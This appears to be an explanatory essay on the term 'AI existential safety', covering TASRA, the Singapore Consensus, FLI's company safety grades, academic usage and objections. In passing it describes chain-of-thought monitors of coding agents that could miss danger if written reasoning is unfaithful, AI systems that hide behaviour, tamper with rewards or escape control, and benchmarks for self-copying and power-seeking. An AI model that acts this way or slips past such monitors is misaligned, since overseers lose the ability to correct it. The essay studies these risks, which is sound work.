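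Problems that arise between many AI systems remain central. Critch and Russell write that most research on societal-scale and existential risks had focused on a single misaligned system. They call an earlier framing by Russell, which treated humanity and its machines as one human and one machine, insufficient for safety. They also consider many copies of one program. If a chatbot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, she gets a pleasant walk, but if a million copies give the same advice, the park fills up. A program may therefore need an estimate of how many copies of it are running.

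Critch and Russell do not explain why they chose "societal-scale", and they neither use the phrase "existential safety" nor cite ARCHES. In 2020, Critch had recommended "societal-scale risk" to avoid arguments over which outcomes are as bad as extinction, and TASRA does avoid those arguments. A few weeks before TASRA appeared, leading AI scientists and executives had also signed a statement that grouped extinction from AI with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

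The wider term, "societal-scale risk", brings back part of the problem Critch found with "AI safety". It excludes a single car crash, but someone working on societal-scale risks may be studying anxiety among email users or human extinction. Still, TASRA explicitly includes extinction among the possible outcomes, so a reader is much less likely to overlook it there than in *Unsolved Problems*.

### AI safety as the common name

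International groups of researchers and officials have kept the broader name "AI safety". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a conference on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society in 11 countries. The document combines proposals from an earlier International AI Safety Report with other research agendas, including one by Hendrycks. ARCHES is not among the agendas it lists.

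The Singapore participants wanted to record points of broad agreement and had to produce a text that several groups could accept as their own, so they tried to include the terminology that researchers in academia, industry and civil society had suggested. Hendrycks, in contrast, said in 2021 that he chose his words to avoid putting off one group of readers.

Some people work under both the broad and the narrow names. Stephen Casper, who held one of FLI's first fellowships in AI existential safety, and Russell both worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists Hendrycks as a contributor, alongside people from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, the EU AI Office and India's technology ministry.

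## Existential safety as a grade for AI companies

FLI, like the Singapore participants, uses "AI safety" for the whole subject. But its AI Safety Index, a report card on leading AI companies, also gives each company a separate grade for "existential safety".

FLI released the first edition of the index in December 2024 and has published three more, the latest in July 2026. The first edition covered six companies, and the category was then called "Existential Safety Strategy", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (2024). By winter 2025, FLI had shortened the name to "Existential Safety". The shorter name fits the category better, since the older one now refers to only one of its four indicators. The phrase is used for the whole index in the headline of Kulp's *Fortune* article *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025), which refers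 to "an existential safety index", although existential safety is only one of the index's six categories.

### How the panel arrives at a grade

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the category concerns how prepared companies are for extreme risks from future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It has four indicators:

- **Existential safety strategy:** whether the company has published a credible, detailed plan for keeping such systems under control. The plan should say when the company would halt development, how it would stop insiders from using a superintelligence to seize political power, and how people would share the benefits if AI replaced human workers.
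- **Internal monitoring and control:** whether the company watches for misbehaviour by the AI systems its own staff use. Staff usually get a new system before the public does, so this is where a dangerous one might first cause trouble.
- **Technical safety research:** how much the company has published that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm.
- **Support for outside researchers:** whether it offers them mentors, money or unusually deep access to its models.

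FLI's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey they send to the companies. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, including one about whether the company had a plan for keeping AGI "controllable, safe and beneficial". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, then gave it to a panel of seven outside experts. The panel includes Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, and Russell, who co-wrote TASRA with Critch.

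Panel members grade the categories that match their expertise. For existential safety, they use this scale:

| Grade | The company's strategy |
|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and based on evidence, with quantitative safeguards |
| B | Strong, with technical methods likely to prevent catastrophic risks |
| C | Basic, with few technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | Weak, with vague or incomplete plans |
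| F | Not credible, because it lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic risk |

Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI then converts the reviewers' letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a score for the category. The overall score is the average of the six category scores. FLI evidently rounds down when it converts scores back into letters, since OpenAI got a C for an overall score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

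Averaging can hide disagreement. A company would get a D+ if three reviewers all gave it a D+, or if two gave it a C and the third gave it an F, because the second set of grades averages 1.33 and a D+ starts at 1.3. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell these cases apart.

The overall grade is also a weak measure of existential safety, which accounts for only a sixth of the grade. If the panel had given Anthropic zero for existential safety in 2026, the company's overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, which is still a C+.

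### The grades and the reasons for them

The United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* reports that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C, in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+. The two latest editions use the same four indicators for existential safety, which makes their grades easier to compare. The winter grades come from the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

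| Company | Existential safety, winter 2025 | Overall, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | D | C |
| Meta | F | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F | F |

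Short summaries of these results can mislead. FLI wrote in its own key findings for 2026 that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, though the best grade was a D+. An AFP report, published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, said that all nine companies were failing against existential threats, but three of them received grades above an F.

The 2026 panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. FLI counted 46 relevant publications by Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 by Google DeepMind, 28 by OpenAI, nine by Meta, four by Alibaba and none by the other four companies. Google DeepMind scored lower than OpenAI despite publishing more.

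Reviewers saw little engagement with existential safety, or little credible strategy, at Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta also got an F, though the reviewers welcomed signs that it had begun to take the subject seriously, such as adding loss of control to the risks in its safety framework. FLI found no company that had published an estimate of how likely its controls were to fail, so none had the quantitative safeguards that an A requires.

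A company can get an F on this scale for increasing catastrophic risk, even if it publishes a lot of research. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and thought this risked an irreversible loss of control. That view could justify an F for both companies. The D+ makes sense only if their safety research partly makes up for the danger of what they are building.

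### How OpenAI got a D+

OpenAI's grade shows how the panel can reach a low mark for a company with a lot of evidence in its favour.

OpenAI told FLI that it had published a plan for keeping AGI under control, and pointed to a web page that sets out principles such as human control and several layers of defence. FLI accepted this as evidence of planning, but found no explicit strategy for ensuring control. OpenAI's safety framework promises to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But it also says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

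The company provided more evidence of internal monitoring. It uses an AI model to review the actions of coding agents used inside the company and their "chains of thought", the reasoning they write down before acting. The monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to depart from its user's intentions or break security rules. One reviewer distrusted this kind of evidence and called chain-of-thought monitoring "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method". If the written reasoning does not reflect what produced the agent's behaviour, a monitor could miss the danger.

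OpenAI also had 28 publications and had committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. The company offered outside researchers up to $1,000 each in credits to use its models.

The monitoring, research and funding fit FLI's description of a C, while the lack of an explicit strategy fits a D. The final grade was D+, which suggests the panel gave the missing strategy a lot of weight. That seems reasonable, because a company can monitor its agents and publish good papers without knowing whether these measures would control a much more capable system.

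### From research to company plans

FLI uses "existential safety" for a kind of research in its fellowships and for a whole company's preparations in the index, where the standard is much higher. Ideally, a company should have a research agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. A company could therefore get a D even if it published dozens of papers that would each qualify a student for a fellowship.

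It is fair to ask more of a company than of a student, who only has to contribute to a solution, because the company may build the system that creates the risk.

The index also covers more than extinction, which was the focus of ARCHES. A good strategy has to address insiders seizing power and mass unemployment, both of which could happen without killing anyone. These requirements overlap with some of ARCHES's concerns about many stakeholders, since they involve how a society could keep control of a company's systems and share the benefits. The indicator on internal monitoring covers one company's control of many systems, a problem for which ARCHES offered no research directions.

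The four indicators largely miss multi/multi delegation, in which many people's systems interact. They do not cover how a company's systems would behave alongside those of its rivals. Even if all nine companies earned an A, their customers' systems could still form something like Critch's Production Web. The requirement to plan for unemployment would help only with the early stages of that scenario. One reviewer came closer to ARCHES, objecting to reliance on interpretability because studying the inside of a model ignores the context in which the model operates.

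The index does reflect competition between companies, through their promises to pause. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build more powerful models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The 2026 version of its policy drops that unilateral promise and commits Anthropic to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development on hold in certain circumstances. In its second, it said it "may" do so, and its third contains no such commitment. Meta replaced its instruction to stop at the most dangerous level with one to continue with mitigations.

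Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on what several developers do, and that imposing strong restrictions on itself regardless of its competitors could be counterproductive. The panel wants each company to treat its promise to pause as binding, whatever its rivals do. It fears that if every promise depends on rivals, no company will pause and all of them will race to lower their standards.

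Both arguments describe the unsafe race in ARCHES but differ on what one participant can achieve by leaving it. A pause by the most careful company could make things worse if the others carried on with less care, or make everyone safer if it persuaded them or their governments to act. The panel's case would be stronger with evidence that rivals would follow. Despite this criticism, Anthropic's grade for existential safety rose from D to D+ between the two editions, the same period in which the company gave up its unilateral promise. With so few graders, a small change in one person's opinion could account for the rise.

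### Objections to the index

Mistral, which came last in 2026, told AFP that the framework did not suit the way it develops models. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that he was very disappointed by the result, and that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but got no response to its survey.

Mistral's objection is weak when applied to existential safety. In the evidence it gave the panel, FLI credited open models with giving outside researchers deep access, and a company that releases its models openly can still publish a plan and monitor its own staff's use of AI. The objection might be stronger in other categories, such as protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

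FLI relies mainly on what companies disclose. It acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy, and that it cannot independently verify the companies' claims. Z.ai got an F even though it told FLI that it had an internal plan for AGI and that it logs its staff's use of AI and analyses it for abnormal activity. It said it had not published the plan because so much about the solutions was still uncertain. The grade means that the public has no good reason to trust the plan, not that the plan is bad. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

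The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigns, and its web pages list the index alongside projects such as the "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The index includes all five companies that FLI names in its fellows' pledge. Some indicators outside the existential safety category also reflect FLI's interests. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company with sound safety practices might still think prohibition is a mistake.

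FLI's main defence is that outside experts decide the grades. It says it chose these people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. When the index began, Tegmark said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) that the public should pay close attention to the experts because of their decades of combined experience. He also told *IEEE Spectrum* that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in a forum post, *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. His tone had changed by 2026, when he said in FLI's press release that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

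Outside graders reduce the problem but do not remove it, because FLI still chooses the panel, the indicators and the evidence. Some panel members also have strong public views about the companies. In a statement FLI published with the 2026 results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". People who have studied the danger for years will naturally have opinions about it, and this does not make their grades wrong, but it is a reason to look at the evidence as well as the letter grades. FLI publishes the grading sheets in full, so a company that thinks the panel has overlooked its strategy can point to the document that contains it.

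## How widely academics adopted the term

Academics seem to rarely use "AI existential safety" in the titles of their papers, the names of their groups and courses, or descriptions of their own work, where "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "existential risk" are easy to find. This judgement is based on examples, because nobody seems to have published a count of how often the phrase appears. FLI's fellowships and company grades use the term, but FLI chose that wording, so they do not show whether academics use it unprompted.

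### Titles and abstracts

ARCHES and the 2023 history by Burden and colleagues both use "existential safety" in their titles. More recent papers about the same danger tend to use "existential risk" or a similar phrase. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has "civilizational risk" in its subtitle, and groups extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment together as existential catastrophes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk*, a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote and whose subtitle begins "Systemic Existential Risks".

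Part of the difference comes from the subject, since a paper about how people might die out will naturally have "risk" in its title. But researchers also use "existential risk" when testing a remedy. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) studies models trained by Constitutional AI, which teaches a model to follow written principles. The results suggest that training an AI to be systematically subordinate to human authorities reduces existential risk but makes it easier for a user to get the AI to do other unsafe things.

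Critch wanted separate terms for cases like this, in which one change improves existential safety but makes safety in general worse. Del Pinal and colleagues describe the case clearly without his term, by contrasting "existential risk" with "general safety".

The closest recent match is in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models with a category called "Catastrophic and Existential AI Safety". The category's seven parts include copying itself maliciously, seeking power and helping someone cause mass harm, but the accompanying explanation is about "existential risk". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) mentions "AI existential safety" in passing, but lists "AI Safety" and "Existential Risk" among its keywords. These writers evidently expect specialists to understand the phrase, but do not rely on it to describe their subject.

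People who use the term "AI safety" may have little need for a longer name. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that people often define the field, openly or by implication, as only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. That definition makes the word "existential" redundant. Critch had predicted that this usage would not last, but five years later it was still common enough for a paper to argue against it. Other authors use "AI safety" in the broad sense. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey, covers existential risks in one subsection.

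### University groups and courses

Some universities have groups that study existential risks of every kind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge works on biological and environmental risks as well as AI, according to its *About us*. Stanford's Luby Lab works with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which covers nuclear war, pandemics and the effects of extreme climate change.

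Groups and courses devoted to AI have a variety of names:

- The University of Bonn has an "AI alignment" lab and started a course of that name in October 2025, as the mAI alignment lab announced.
- Students at the University of Chicago run an "AI safety" group within XLab, a laboratory for the study of existential threats, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*.
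- Birkbeck, part of the University of London, has an "AI Containment Research Group".
- CSER uses the plain heading *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for its own work on the subject.

None of these uses "AI existential safety", but they are only examples, so a university group with that name may exist. CSER's name is weak evidence of whether academics adopted the term, because it dates from 2012, eight years before ARCHES, and institutions seldom rename themselves to follow a new term. The Bonn course is better evidence, because its organisers could have chosen any name in use in 2025.

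### How researchers describe themselves

Krueger, who co-wrote the report that made the term the name of a research agenda, uses it for his own work in one place. On the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, he writes that the primary goal of his work is "to increase AI existential safety". But he was answering a form that asked about his interest in "AI Existential Safety", and the page still lists him at Cambridge, which he has since left for Montreal.

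Elsewhere he uses other terms. His Mila profile describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, abbreviated to "AI x-risk", and lists alignment, safety and ethics among his research areas. He is an "AI safety professor" on the funding site Manifund and an "AI safety researcher" in the note introducing his January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that aims to organise the public against "societal-scale risks from AI".

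Critch worried that people who said "safety" would never analyse extinction properly, but Krueger did both. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his 2026 memoir, he recalls telling strangers at conferences around 2016 that he worked on "AI Safety". When they asked what that was, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They were polite and went back to talking about computer vision. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it, according to openparliament.ca. The taboo he describes suggests that many others who said "safety" did not analyse extinction properly.

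Critch's usage has changed too. In an undated forum comment, he said he had spent about five years promoting "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" as replacements for "long-term AI risk" and "long-term AI safety". He disliked "long-term" because it suggests a problem people can put off. For audiences who did not know what the "x" meant, he recommended "large scale risk".

In other comments, Critch gave another reason for the wording of ARCHES. He wanted people to be able to support existential safety without joining the effective altruism movement or accepting longtermism, the view that the interests of far-future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. But judging by a list of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he last used "existential safety" in a title there in June 2022. The titles of his 2024 essays refer to "safety" and "AI healthtech". He now runs a healthcare AI company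 and says his research aims to address societal-scale safety problems.

FLI opens each of its profiles of other academics with the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", and this wording can influence the answers. On the Future of Life Institute's *Muhao Chen* page, Chen, of UC Davis, repeats the phrase, then explains that his research is about making advanced AI trustworthy, and gives jailbreaks and data leaks as examples of present failures. Qin Liu, also at Davis, describes working on "alignment, control, and behavioral steering". Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland writes about "existential risk". All three accept a question that uses FLI's term, but they describe their work in more familiar terms.

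### A history written under the new name

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, is the fullest academic use of the term since ARCHES. Burden and colleagues take their definition from Critch's November 2020 essay and apply it to about 70 years of thought:

| Period | What they include | Terms from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | Turing, Good and Vinge on machines that surpass people | Ultraintelligent machine, singularity |
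| 2000 to 2014 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the goals of a superintelligence | Friendly AI, superintelligence |
| After 2014 | Technical research, forecasting and governance | Alignment, AI safety |

They write that much of this thought is about understanding alignment, and the four research directions they describe are all alignment research in a broad sense. Iterated amplification breaks a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Interpretability is the search for the algorithms inside a neural network, and embedded agency is the mathematical study of an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

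Burden and colleagues adopted Critch's term but wrote mainly about alignment, although Critch had wanted to separate the two. They describe four scenarios in which AI escapes human control. Two of these involve many systems, but in all four the systems pursue objectives that people did not want. They mention Critch's Production Web essay in a footnote.

They also include tests that have little direct connection to extinction. AI Safety Gridworlds, for example, tests whether simple programs in small artificial worlds cause side effects or get rewards in unintended ways. Burden and colleagues point out that such tests are also useful for self-driving cars. This research could help prevent extinction, but so could most AI safety research, so their label does not separate the two fields.

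They conclude that a "formalised academic discipline" has emerged, citing new institutions, more money, several research programmes and shared tests. These are good evidence of an organised research community, but a discipline normally also has departments, degrees and journals. They identify none of these for AI existential safety. They estimate that "only hundreds of people" work on it, but do not explain how they counted.

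Many of their sources are blog posts, forum posts and preprints. Paul Christiano's case against sudden progress in AI comes from his blog, and Ben Garfinkel's criticism of the standard arguments comes from a podcast. Much of the discipline's central debate therefore took place outside academic publishing, though that does not make either argument worse. The chapter shows that three scholars could write a coherent history under the name "AI existential safety", but it does not show that the people in that history saw themselves as members of one discipline.

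### What studies of the field have measured

Three studies from 2025 give figures for neighbouring terms and ideas. None of them reports how often researchers write "existential safety".

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed research on AI safety to find out which risks it addresses. On 1 November 2023, they searched the Web of Science and Scopus databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After reading and filtering, they kept 383.

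They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, for example when a classifier fails because some of its training data is mislabelled. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which covers systems that tamper with their own reward signals and includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly. They concluded that peer-reviewed research on AI safety covers far more than preventing extinction.

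The search partly explains this breadth. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics, so it brings in work on noisy data that people would do even if nobody worried about AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did exclude papers that expressed no clear need for safe AI algorithms. But the search could miss a paper that mentioned only "existential risk", and the researchers acknowledge that they left out the forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review is convincing evidence that AI safety includes a lot of ordinary engineering, but a different search would give different proportions.

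Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether people who study AI safety work with people who study AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check by a language model, they selected 6,442 papers:

| Keywords in the paper | Papers | Share |
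|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

The safety-only papers are about 2.8% of all papers at those conferences. "Safety" here covers robustness and interpretability as well as existential risk, so the share about extinction must be smaller.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, either safety or ethics, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But by their classification, 51% of the authors in this network had used both safety and ethics keywords across their papers. The two groups seem to collaborate too little, though many researchers have interests in both fields.

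Field's survey looked at what AI experts know. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

| Idea | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) | 58% | 63% |
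| Instrumental convergence (systems with different goals seeking the same means, such as resources) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% |

The abstract gives a different figure, with only 21% having heard of instrumental convergence, which contradicts the figures above. On either figure, "alignment" was much better known than the more specialised terms. Field did not ask about "existential safety", but that term is unlikely to be better known than "alignment", since its literature is smaller.

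The survey had a response rate of 10%, so it may overrepresent people who already had strong opinions about AI risk. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about these ideas, and suggested that better communication should begin with the basic concepts. Their lack of knowledge may explain their lack of concern, but people who think a danger isn't real also have little reason to read about it.

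### The objection that extinction is speculative

Some academics dislike the word "existential" because nobody has ever observed the catastrophe it refers to. Burden and colleagues recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed two prominent believers in a technological singularity at or beyond "the visionary fringe", and compared the belief to the Christian Rapture. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's comparison only works if powerful AI is a long way off, which is much harder to argue in 2026 than it was a decade ago. Still, 42% of Field's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

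A more serious version of the objection is about the quality of the arguments. Burden and colleagues summarise the traditional case as follows:

1. Sudden progress will produce a superintelligent AI that pursues goals and can dominate the world.
2. Almost any goal would lead such an AI to seize resources and cause an existential catastrophe.
3. So building one will end in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

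Garfinkel criticised the second step with an example about aeroplanes. Only one combination of open and closed windows has every window closed, but that does not mean most planes will fly with a window open, because engineers do not choose the combination at random. They do not choose the goals of AI systems at random either. The same problem weakens the Human Fragility Argument in ARCHES.

Burden and colleagues reply that engineers would need time to notice and correct bad behaviour, and that an AI system might quite suddenly become good at hiding its behaviour. They also argue that catastrophe does not require sudden progress, since people could hand over control gradually. They consider the case for existential risk plausible, and cite a report that put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. That figure is itself a judgement, so it will not satisfy anyone who objects to speculation as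 such.

Turing answered that more general complaint in advance. In a passage that Burden and colleagues quote, he wrote that conjectures do no harm if people keep them separate from proved facts, and that they "suggest useful lines of research". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes eight principles meant to turn this sort of caution into rules, including being open about methods, having others try to break a safety claim, and auditing one's own uncertainty.

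Such rules would make bad arguments easier to spot, but they cannot supply the missing evidence. Tests such as *ForesightSafety Bench* supply some by measuring how often today's models give unsafe responses in situations related to loss of control, though it remains a conjecture that such responses could lead to the end of humanity.

### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" against research on existential risk. It holds that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to an unlikely future disaster delays fairness and leaves less for people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised communities. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, similarly argues that existential risk has crowded out more pressing conversations, according to Johnathan Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*.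 Birkbeck's *AI Containment Research Group* lists disinformation, privacy and bias as the dangers critics have in mind.

Krueger called this zero-sum thinking. He added that preventing extinction might require major scientific breakthroughs or a coordinated international response, so waiting until the danger was close could be too late. Critch was more conciliatory, because he thought discussing one kind of harm made it easier to discuss the others.

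The 12 conferences had slightly more papers on ethics than on safety, which is weak evidence that safety research has not driven out ethics research. Two of the conferences specialise in ethics, which raises its total, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in extinction. Wooldridge's complaint is also about public conversation, which a count of papers does not measure. Someone could test it by comparing news coverage, grants and parliamentary time for the two subjects before and after 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction.

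A harsher version of this criticism is that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Krueger answers that the concern is older than Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is right that these companies did not invent the concern, but they could still benefit from it now, so his answer does not settle whether they exaggerate it. However, a company's motive for repeating a claim is weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

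### The objection that existential framing excludes people

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are concerned about what happens when people treat "AI safety" as a synonym for preventing extinction. They describe three drawbacks:

- Researchers who came to AI safety for other reasons may feel that they do not belong.
- The public may think that AI safety has nothing to do with everyday failures.
- People who reject predictions of extinction may also resist useful safety measures.

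Critch had made nearly the same complaint from the other side, and his narrower term would help with the first two drawbacks. It would help less with the third, because a government that justified a rule by extinction risk would still lose the support of people who did not believe in it.

*What Is AI Safety?* argues that the best conception of the field does not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and smaller ones, which is a difficulty for Critch's solution. If the same method can stop a car from crashing and a superintelligence from killing everyone, dividing the people who work on it into two fields could do harm. Critch could answer that he described existential safety as a special case of AI safety, so naming it need not divide anyone, just as cardiology has its own name but is still part of medicine. A separate name might still lead to separate conferences and friendships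 in practice, and the divide between safety and ethics is some reason to worry that it would.

### Rejecting the word without rejecting the research

Academics who avoid "existential safety" may still support the work it describes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not want to diminish the importance of engaging critically with existential risk, and Kasirzadeh has published her own analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Rees, who made fun of the singularity, later helped found CSER.

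Field's survey suggests that many less prominent researchers hold similarly mixed views. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Such a person might well dislike the phrase "AI existential safety" and still be glad that a colleague was working on the subject.

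*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, then argues that safety measures could make things worse. Safety research that prevents minor failures might allow developers to build systems whose eventual failure would be much more destructive, just as a climber who avoids small falls may get high enough for a later fall to be fatal.

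The argument depends mainly on the assumption that a serious failure will eventually happen whatever researchers do. If safety work can prevent that failure, or keep systems weak enough for people to recover from it, the conclusion does not follow. Critch had a milder form of the same worry about robustness research, but he concluded that researchers should choose their projects more carefully rather than give up on safety.
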